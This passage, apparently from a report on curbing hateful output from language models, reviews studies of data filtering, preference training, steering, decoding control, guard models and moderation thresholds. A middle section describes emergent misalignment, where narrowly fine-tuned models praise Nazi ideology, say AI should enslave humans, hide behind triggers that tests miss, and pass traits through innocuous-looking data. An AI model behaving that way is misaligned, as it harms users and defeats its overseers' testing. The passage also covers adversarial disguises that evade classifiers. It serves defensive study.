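Filtering also harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Predictions worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering widened an existing gap in how well the model predicted tweets in African-American English and tweets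 in the English more typical of white Americans. These gaps are consistent with the bias of toxicity classifiers against certain identity words and dialects.

Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations for each method, and the raters agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity. But after the strongest measures, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", which Perspective tends to flag even in harmless text.

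### Keeping some toxic data

Filtering may also make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version's training data included the same amount of text from C4. Text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, made up between 0 and 25% of the data.

A model represents many concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. In an experiment with a tiny artificial model, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common. The researchers reason that if a model is trained on little abusive text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with harmless concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity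 would damage those concepts too.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, in which they found directions associated with toxicity in 30 of the model's components and shifted its internal activity away from them as it wrote. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and two kinds of further training. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, which mostly avoids slurs, and from RealToxicityPrompts.

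| Correction | Clean data, ToxiGen | Clean data, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan, ToxiGen | 10% 4chan, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

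Without correction, the model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained on none. After each type of correction, it was less toxic than the clean model. With steering, the benefit was largest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan and shrank at higher proportions.

The steering results overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged that model more. Its loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, since their losses were nearly equal. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but not on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The result for preference training is more convincing, because the two models had almost the same loss and the 4chan model was less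 toxic on both tests.

A result from Welbl and colleagues fits this explanation. A toxicity classifier built on their model's internal activity worked slightly less well when they had strictly filtered the training data (an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78). But Li and colleagues added the 4chan text to a fixed amount of clean text, so their more toxic models were also trained on more text in total, which may have helped them. The models were also tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues' study is a good reason to test a filter together with the training that follows it, but only weak evidence for adding abusive text to a commercial model's training data. A company that did so would be left with the more toxic model if a later change undid the correction.

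### What preference training changes

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares the model in training with it:

loss = −log σ(β log *P* − β log *N*)

*P* is the preferred answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and *N* is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change.

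At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, *P* ÷ *N* is 4. With β at 1, the loss is then −log 0.8, or 0.22. Training lowers the loss through many small adjustments. Because the loss depends only on *P* ÷ *N*, training can also lower it by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

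Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) on a version of GPT-2. They made 24,576 training pairs by having GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once while a classifier steered it towards toxicity. Training finished after about 6,000 pairs. On the 1,199 especially challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

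The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses between, rose from 21.7 to 23.3, a small decline in quality.

In the trial by Li and colleagues, preference training cut the clean model's toxicity by only about 5%. Much of the difference from Lee and colleagues' result is probably due to the content of the training pairs. Lee and colleagues used only pairs that contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, whereas Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse answers. A company can't assume that a model has learned to avoid racism just because its developer used preference training.

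Lee and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-2. The model contains about 98,000 vectors (lists of numbers) that it can add to its running representation of a text, and each makes certain tokens more probable. The researchers identified 128 that promoted toxic words. Subtracting one of these while the original model generated text lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that these vectors help to cause toxic output.

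Training GPT-2 with direct preference optimization (DPO) made it less toxic but left its toxic vectors almost unchanged. Tiny changes spread across the rest of the model shifted its internal activity so that it triggered those vectors less often. Reactivating the vectors made the model toxic again.

This result covers only one small model and one training method, but it helps to explain why an unusual prompt or further training can bring abuse back. Other researchers have tried to edit the toxic parameters directly. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) review earlier work in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* and describe a method called DINM that does this in a few training steps. They warn that developers must check that such edits do not harm the model's other abilities.

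### Hateful answers after unrelated training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. This can bring back hateful answers even if the examples contain no hate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it.

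The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others stated that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The 20% and 50% rates cover all harmful answers, not only racist ones.

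Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code without saying so is malicious, and a malicious character might also say hateful things.

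In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

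On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including vicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give it, because imitating them makes the training examples more probable. The model then also imitates those characters' other behavior.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the features' origins, they found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. The effect apparently depends on whether a model is trained to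 answer as a bad character or only on text about one.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may also blur the differences between the characters a model can play. The two explanations are compatible, and both place the problem in patterns the model acquired before fine-tuning.

Filtering the pretraining data did not prevent misalignment in the one direct test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one whose data was filtered. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The study was about how AI is discussed in the training data, so removing racist text might work differently, but nobody has shown that it does.

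Checking the fine-tuning data is more promising. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. They warn that smaller shares can also be dangerous. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that checking also has limits. In that study, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences, which no toxicity filter would flag, could still become misaligned.

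Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on correct code for only 35 steps of four examples each, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code, which suggests that the repair had partly masked the effects of the earlier training, much as preference training did in GPT-2.

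*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, including further training on helpful and harmless answers, can hide a model's misalignment until a particular context triggers it. A low misalignment score on the usual questions is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has worked.

### Control during generation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust each choice of token. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this with two helper models. They trained one on comments that no rater had called toxic, and the other on comments that at least half the raters had called toxic. Before choosing a token, all three models score every token in the vocabulary, and the program combines the scores:

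next-token probabilities = softmax(*z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻))

Here *z* is the base model's scores, *z*⁺ the non-toxic model's and *z*⁻ the toxic model's. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The number α sets the strength of the correction. The table shows the calculation for a choice between two tokens with α at 1.

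| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (*z*) | 2 | 2 |
| Non-toxic model (*z*⁺) | 0 | 2 |
| Toxic model (*z*⁻) | 3 | 1 |
| Combined score | −1 | 3 |
| Probability before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after | 2% | 98% |

The base model gave the two tokens equal probability. The toxic model scored the first token much higher than the non-toxic model did, so that token's probability fell from 50% to about 2%. If both of these models had given a token the same score, its combined score would not have changed. The method therefore mostly leaves alone the many words that are equally common in polite and abusive comments. To keep the text fluent, Liu and colleagues also allowed only tokens to which the base model gave a fairly high probability.

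DExperts was tested on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using a large version of GPT-2 as the base model. The table compares it with other methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicted the generated text.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52% | 25 | 0.09 |
| Further training on the least toxic 2% of web text | 36% | 31 | 0.09 |
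| GeDi, another method with a helper model | 22% | 60 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 12% | 38 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 13% | 32 | 0.33 |
| DExperts, toxic helper only | 19% | 52 | 0.25 |

DExperts removed the most toxicity, and with large helper models its text was nearly as fluent as text from the model given further training. The non-toxic helper alone did much worse, with a toxicity probability of 46%, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the toxic and non-toxic helpers. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi. A company could therefore train a toxic helper on the kind of abuse it worries about most.

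The difference in toxicity was smaller in human ratings than in Perspective's scores. Raters compared pairs of continuations and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This is partly because most of GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts are also harmless, whereas the toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations. The raters found the two equally fluent.

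Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smallest version of GPT-2 and a single continuation per prompt. DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero. They then tested implicit hate with prompts from ToxiGen, and 1.5% of the continuations scored as toxic. They take this as a sign that DExperts handles implicit hate less well, because the toxic helper had learned mainly from open abuse.

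That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Surana and colleagues did not run GPT-2 without DExperts on the ToxiGen prompts, so it is unclear whether the rate fell from 2% or from 20%. They also relied on Perspective, which missed 75% of implicit hate in an earlier audit and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless statements. At those error rates, a flagged share of 1.5% would mean that about 2% of the continuations were hateful and two thirds of the flags were mistakes.

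In the replication, generating 20 tokens also took ten times as long (2.0 seconds instead of 0.2), while Liu and colleagues had found that it took two to three and a half times as long. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one. Surana and colleagues had trouble fitting all three into their computer's memory, which may account for some of the additional delay.

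On the ToxiGen prompts, the average time rose again, to 3.2 seconds, probably because the system wrote 30 tokens instead of 20. At a tenth of a second per token, 30 tokens would take 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues suggest that the system had to work harder to find safe words, but DExperts does the same amount of calculation for each token whether the choice is easy or hard.

A business that rents a model from another company can use DExperts only if the supplier reveals the token scores. Liu and colleagues could apply it to a small version of GPT-3 because OpenAI at the time disclosed the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They reduced the model's toxicity probability from 52% to 11%. The helper models must also use the same vocabulary as the base model, since the formula adds their scores token by token.

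### System prompts

Almost any business can write a system prompt. Li and colleagues came closest to testing one when they instructed their models to be respectful and unbiased and to avoid stereotypes. In the model trained without 4chan text, the instruction lowered toxicity by 22% on the ToxiGen prompts but had practically no effect on RealToxicityPrompts. In the model trained on some 4chan text, it lowered toxicity by 41% and 46% respectively. Loss barely changed in either model.

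An instruction can only draw on what a model has already learned, so the effect may have been larger on the second model because it had a clearer concept of toxicity. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions. A current chatbot has been, so it would probably respond more strongly, including to bad instructions, as Grok did in July 2025.

A system prompt does not guarantee how a model will behave, so a company should test the prompt on hostile conversations as well as ordinary ones, and test it again whenever the company changes the wording or the supplier changes the model.

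### Testing before release

Developers test models before release to find failures that remain after training. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a model misbehave. The developer can then add training examples, change the model's instructions or delay the release. Testing reduces toxicity only if somebody acts on the results, and only for failures that the testers thought to look for. For example, Microsoft stress-tested Tay but did not test how it would respond to a crowd of users.

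Software can search for failures much faster than people can. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that alters a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. It succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the model trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. Strong steering lowered those rates to 46% and 38.5%. Steering clearly made both models harder to attack, but the difference between the two steered models is only 15 prompts and may be due to chance. The prompts covered harmful requests in general, so the success rate for racist text could differ.

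The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Surana and colleagues describe a set of 2,546 prompts that other researchers selected from more than a million real conversations with 25 models. These prompts drew out more toxicity than ToxiGen's did, even when the prompts in both sets were about equally toxic. Users had already found weaknesses that artificial prompts missed.

Tests can also miss emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals would pass them. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when they asked for replies in a format used by programmers, which resembled the training data. Some models that had seemed normal then gave misaligned answers. Other models gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, which even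 a large set of test prompts may not include.

Examining a model's internal activity may reveal a problem before its answers do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model's answers to the usual questions still showed no misalignment. The feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the normal ones. But they already knew what kind of misbehavior they were looking for, and the check requires access to the model's internal activity, which most businesses that fine-tune a rented model do not have. These businesses can still test for hateful answers after fine-tuning, even if the job has nothing to do with race and the training examples look harmless.

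### Comparing the measures

The table gives one result for each measure. Perplexity makes the declines in fluency roughly comparable, since an increase of *d* in loss multiplies perplexity by e^*d*. The DExperts figure is less comparable because it describes the text the model generated, not how well the model predicts text written by people.

| Measure | Toxicity before and after | Rise in perplexity | Main cost |
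|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest data filter (Welbl and colleagues) | 44% to 17% of harmless prompts | 34% | Training a new model; worse coverage of minorities |
| Preference training (Lee and colleagues) | Average score of 0.45 to 0.21 | 8% | About 6,000 pairs of answers |
| DExperts with large helpers (Liu and colleagues) | 52% to 13% of harmless prompts | 27% | Two extra models; 3.6 times the generation time |
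| Strong steering, clean model (Li and colleagues) | Average score of 31 to 13 | 32% | Access to the model's internal activity |
| Written instruction, clean model (Li and colleagues) | Average score of 31 to 31 | 2% | A few extra lines in every prompt |

These rows can't be ranked precisely because the studies used different models and prompts, and probably different versions of Perspective. The same method can give very different results. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust a model's internal activity as it writes, cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 from 48% to 17% in the original RealToxicityPrompts study. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a larger GPT-2, the probability barely changed from 52%, and each continuation took 25 seconds to generate.

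Preference training looks like the best starting point for a company that builds its own model. It removed about half of the measured toxicity with little loss of fluency, and it does not slow the model down. But later training or an unusual prompt can undo it, so it needs support from other measures. Combining measures can help a great deal. When Welbl and colleagues added an output filter to their strictest training-data filter, the toxicity probability for harmless prompts fell from 17% to 1%.

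None of these trials measured wrongful refusals, which may be what chatbot users notice most. GPT-2 and Olmo-1B continue whatever text they are given, so there were no refusals to measure. The nearest equivalent is the loss of coverage that Welbl and colleagues found, which suggests that people asking about minority groups or writing in a minority dialect are the most likely to be refused.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day, 100 of them abusive, and a new round of preference training halves the number of abusive replies but makes the model refuse one more harmless question in every thousand. Each day, the training would prevent 50 abusive replies and cause about 1,000 more wrongful refusals. A developer can check for this by asking the model harmless questions about racism, slurs and minority groups before and after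 the training and counting the refusals.

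## Trials of measures that strengthen filters and contain failures

Even a well-trained chatbot will occasionally write something abusive, so its operator needs a filter to catch the abuse and a way to limit the damage when the filter misses it. Researchers have tested several ways to build better filters. There is less evidence on how to contain failures, and most of it comes from incidents.

### Repairing altered text before scoring

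Altered spelling hides an insult from many classifiers because it breaks the word into unfamiliar tokens. One remedy is to restore the usual spelling before scoring the text. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested this on Perspective in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. They took 24 comments that Perspective had scored above 60% and generated 1,000 lightly disguised and 1,000 heavily disguised versions of each. Their program searched every version for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms and replaced each match with the listed term.

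Without repair, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments when lightly disguised and for 22 when heavily disguised. With repair, it came within 0.03 of the original score for all but three comments under light disguise and all but four under heavy disguise. The largest remaining drop was 0.26. Repair nearly doubled the scoring time.

The test favoured the program because the researchers had built the list from words in the same 24 comments. On a real forum, a new slur or coded term would not be on the list, so it would pass through unrepaired. The researchers also did not run the program on harmless comments, where repair can create false positives. A program that reads digits as letters can turn a part number into an insult, and one that ignores spaces can find an insult in the adjoining letters of two harmless words.

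Even if repairing disguised text rarely creates an insult in a harmless post, these errors matter because most posts are harmless. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are hateful, that 500 of those are disguised, and that repair lets the filter catch 400 of the 500. If repair also creates an insult in one in a thousand harmless posts, the filter will wrongly flag 990 more posts. An operator can reduce the harm from these errors by sending a moderator the posts that the filter flags only after repair, along with the original text.

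Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano also tried deleting negated insults before scoring. For a sentence saying that some voters were *not* idiots, this lowered the toxicity score from 86% to 25%. Deletion is riskier than correcting spelling because it removes part of what the person wrote, and a denial can be sarcastic.

In a newer trial, reported in *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a program that repairs altered text for a Polish safety classifier. To protect some harmless text, it leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. The researchers applied six kinds of alteration to 520 harmful prompts. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over five categories of harm, fell from 0.496 to 0.405, and repair raised it to 0.473. But the program reversed alterations the researchers had made themselves, so the trial gives little evidence of how well it would work against users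 who adapt to it. About 97% of the prompts concerned crime. None was harmless, so this trial could not measure false alarms on harmless text either.

### Reading characters instead of tokens

A classifier that reads single characters or bytes needs less repair. A byte is a unit of computer storage that can hold one ordinary English letter. The model that Lees and colleagues built for Perspective reads blocks of one to four bytes around each position, scores each block size, and combines the blocks in proportion to their scores. It learns in training which groups of letters are useful. Changing one letter then affects only the blocks that contain it, and the rest of the word remains recognizable.

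Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in Civil Comments with similar-looking characters. Their byte-based model and the token-based models performed about equally well on unaltered text. All of them got worse when letters were replaced, but the byte-based model did best at every level of replacement. The researchers then trained two models further on text with 30% of its letters replaced. The byte-based model recovered fully, to an AUC of 0.860, while a token-based model reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on clean text.

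On ordinary English comments, a token-based model that Jigsaw had tailored to online discussion did slightly better than the byte-based model (an AUC of 0.982 against 0.977). Reading bytes also did little to help detect covert toxicity, such as microaggressions. Even after training for that task, the byte-based models reached a test AUC of only about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

Speed was the main obstacle to using models that read text as bytes, because a text contains several times as many bytes as tokens. Lees and colleagues shortened the sequence inside the model and removed the half of the network that generates text. The version that Jigsaw launched for ten languages in December 2021 typically responded in about 200 milliseconds, and a smaller one took 45 milliseconds in load tests.

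Many classifiers still read tokens and remain vulnerable to altered spelling. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters in tweets cut a standard token-based classifier's F1 score from 97.5% to 76.2%. Working from bytes also seems to help language models. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model that builds words from bytes and loses less accuracy than a token-based model when the text of questions is corrupted. Those questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the benefit for detecting abuse is still an inference.

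### Training on altered examples

Developers can also keep a classifier's design and change its training data. In adversarial training, they add correctly labelled adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misjudges them while people still understand them. Good examples are hard to produce in quantity because software that alters a toxic comment until a classifier passes it sometimes removes the toxicity. If developers label the result toxic anyway, they teach the classifier to flag harmless text.

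In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of checked examples. They ran 25 existing automated methods on toxic Wikipedia comments and tweets to target three of their own classifiers, which produced 936,742 candidates. They then removed duplicates, ungrammatical text, text that did not read as human-written, and text that was no longer toxic. An example counted as toxic only if a small language model and a classifier trained on human labels both judged it toxic. After each step, people checked a random sample of 200.

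| After this step | Examples left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic text removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

About 6% of the final collection, or some 15,000 examples, is probably still not toxic. The last step also discarded a lot of good material. Based on people's judgements, it cut the number of toxic examples from about 353,000 to about 249,000, so roughly three quarters of the 137,110 examples it removed were toxic. Because two models had to recognise the toxicity, the subtlest abuse is probably underrepresented in what remains.

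Zhu and colleagues then trained two classifiers, DistilBERT and Detoxify, with and without altered examples. They tested both classifiers on altered toxic comments kept out of training and on altered harmless comments designed to cause false alarms.

| Altered examples in the training data | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | Detoxify: toxic missed | Detoxify: harmless flagged |
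|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 56% | 54% | 2% |
| Unfiltered toxic candidates | 17% | 76% | 23% | 24% |
| TaeBench | 15% | 75% | 23% | 23% |
| TaeBench and an equal share of harmless examples | 16% | 53% | 23% | 4% |

Adversarial training cut DistilBERT's misses by four fifths and Detoxify's by more than half, and lowered each classifier's F1 on ordinary comments by only about one point. But both classifiers flagged far more of the altered harmless text, apparently because they had learned to treat alteration as a sign of abuse. Adding harmless altered examples in equal proportion reversed most of this increase for Detoxify and all of it for DistilBERT, though DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the altered harmless text.

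Unfiltered candidates worked almost as well as the same number of elaborately filtered ones for DistilBERT, and equally well for Detoxify. A company with a limited budget would do better to spend it on collecting harmless altered text than on perfecting the toxic examples.

The starting figure of 75% is high partly because the software kept only texts that had evaded similar classifiers. The training and test examples also came from the same 25 methods, so the gains could be smaller against a new kind of disguise.

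Zhu and colleagues also ran the altered Wikipedia comments through existing filters. Llama Guard, an early guard model, missed 77% of the toxic comments and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit run with GPT-3.5, missed only 9% of the toxic comments but flagged 60% of the harmless ones. The published version of Detoxify flagged 81% of the harmless comments, while the copy the researchers had retrained without altered examples flagged 2%. False alarms on this kind of text evidently depend heavily on how a classifier was trained and set up.

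### Guard models that apply a written policy

A company that wants to change what a trained classifier counts as hate speech has to collect new labels and train it again. With a guard model, the company edits a document. The model reads the policy, the text and a question such as whether the text breaks the policy. The program can turn the model's next-token probabilities into a score:

score = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

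If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The operator still has to choose a threshold.

Guard models can be as accurate as much larger general models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters and the best general language models both caught 93–96% of harmful prompts, with similarly few false positives. The specialised filters were typically about five times as fast. The test contained only clear cases, and 100 of its 1,400 prompts were hate speech. The researchers left hate speech out of their tests of chatbot replies and jailbreaks because most of the hate speech prompts were statements, not requests. The study therefore doesn't show how well these systems would stop racist replies.

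*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) focuses on hate speech and includes a newer type of filter called a decision model. Like a guard model, a decision model reads written criteria, but it can only return one of the answers it is offered. The table shows results for systems that received each dataset's own definition of hate, measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text.

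| System | Texts written to fool classifiers | Social media comments | HateXplain | *HateCheck* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, general language model | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |
| Jev, hosted decision model | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| CoPE, guard model | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.936 |
| Decider, small decision model | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 |

Scores on *HateCheck* show progress on negation. In 2020, Perspective correctly classified 4% of the test's 133 negated sentences. GPT-6 Sol's overall score implies that it got more than 40% of them right, even if all its mistakes fell on those sentences. The definition given to GPT-6 Sol helped by stating that negated hate is not hateful. The test's sentences may also have been in its training data, because they have been public for years.

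No system was best on all four datasets. Decider came last on two of them but clearly led on social media comments. Conventional classifiers' scores fell the most, by up to 54 points, when Paschalides and colleagues tested them on a dataset they had not been trained on.

Supplying the written definition changed up to 28% of a model's decisions, but it significantly improved agreement with the labels in only 29% of comparisons and worsened it in another 29%. Splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, improved agreement in 20% of comparisons and worsened it in about 37%. The people who labelled the data may not have followed the definitions closely, so these results don't prove that the models ignored them. Still, a company can't assume that a more detailed policy will make its filter more accurate.

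A model may apply rules more accurately when it is also given past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, asked Jev, a decision model, which of Facebook's 41 hate speech policies a sentence broke, if any. Jev was right 29% of the time with the policies alone and 52% of the time when they added the five most similar sentences from a set of earlier decisions. Laya, a second decision model, improved only from 6% to 16%. A model can also repeat mistakes in past decisions, so a company should check them before supplying them.

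Older classifiers remain competitive at detecting plain offensiveness. On a set of 14,046 tweets, the best version of Detoxify classified 81% correctly and Jev 74%, though their F1 scores were almost equal. On HateXplain, Jev's F1 score was 65.5% and Detoxify's was at most 57%. By contrast, *Optimus* (2025) reports that classifiers built on the language model Llama 2 Chat outperformed both Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, with an average F1 score of 90.3%.

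Results in English do not always carry over to other languages. On a test of Polish cyberbullying, Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.26, while Górski and colleagues reached 0.67 with a classifier about a fifth of its size. Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", and it gave this label to about half of the texts in the cyberbullying test. On a larger set of Polish posts, counting "controversial" as a flag raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.62 but also raised the share of harmless posts it flagged from 8% to 47%. The smaller classifier flagged 86% of the harmless posts in that set.

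Górski and colleagues also cite an earlier test on real Polish user traffic, where harmful text was rare. Only 11% of Qwen3Guard's flags were correct, compared with 78% for Bielik Guard, a small classifier trained on labels from Polish volunteers.

Cost can matter more than a point or two of accuracy. On *HateCheck*, Jev came within 1.6 points of the best commercial language model at about 3% of the cost. *DeTox-Fed* (2026) compared a locally run classifier with hosted language models on conversations from two decentralised social networks. A single pass with a hosted model cost $5 to $53, depending on the model, the instructions and the network. The local classifier needed training first, but then had no per-conversation fee or rate limit.

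### Moving from Perspective

Perspective's users have until 31 December 2026 to switch. Discourse, which makes forum software, used to offer a Perspective plugin and now directs its customers to workflows built on decision models. Its staff describe these models as very cheap, and every hosting plan includes them. Before that, Discourse recommended a feature in which a language model follows each community's own instructions.

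Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the other main toxicity filters. Detoxify is free and runs on a company's own computers, but it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and according to its documentation it treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its list of categories is fixed, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the model's name. Customers who use Llama Guard or ShieldGemma have to keep a record of each version of the policy.

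A forum that replaces Perspective with any other tool will need to set a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier does not mean the same as 0.8 from another. While Perspective still works, the forum can score a sample of recent posts with both tools and have moderators judge the posts for which the results differ. From January, the forum will have only its stored Perspective scores for comparison.

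### Human review between two thresholds

A filter with a single threshold handles every case automatically, including borderline ones. An operator can instead set two thresholds, publish text that scores below the lower one, block text that scores above the upper one, and have a person decide the rest.

Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, with similar past decisions as a guide, and it correctly classified 86.7% of them as safe or unsafe. Its reported confidence was at least 0.8 on 71.9% of the posts, and 94.3% of those decisions were correct. If people reviewed every post below that level, they would handle 281 of every 1,000, and Jev would get about 41 of the other 719 wrong. If the reviewers judged nine in ten of their posts correctly, total mistakes per 1,000 posts would fall from 133 to about 69.

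This result was calculated from labelled posts and was not tested with working moderators. About 30% of the posts were unsafe, far more than on most platforms, and the unsafe category was broader than hate speech. The method also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. When Laya's confidence was at least 0.8, it was right 63% of the time, slightly below its average of 66%. An operator should therefore check a model's confident decisions against human labels before using them without human review.

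Human review suits public posts, which can wait a few minutes, but not private chats, where the user expects an answer within seconds. If the filter is uncertain about a chat reply, the operator could use a slower, more accurate model or send a prepared answer. On forums, the lower threshold can trigger a warning instead. Discourse's guide to the Perspective plugin suggested warning people before they posted at a score of 0.85 and flagging posts to moderators at about 0.9. The plugin flagged posts only after they had appeared, so other users might already have read them.

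### Containing a failure

Some measures limit how much abuse a faulty system can publish. Most of the evidence for them comes from incidents they might have prevented or shortened.

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Human review of uncertain cases | Calculated from labelled posts |
| Filtering replies before publication | Laboratory tests on generated text |
| Limits on repeated attempts | Incidents such as Tay |
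| Staged release | Incidents such as Tay and Grok in July 2025 |
| Monitoring | Incidents such as Lee Luda and Grok in July 2025 |
| Quick rollback | Incidents such as Darth Vader and Grok in July 2025 |

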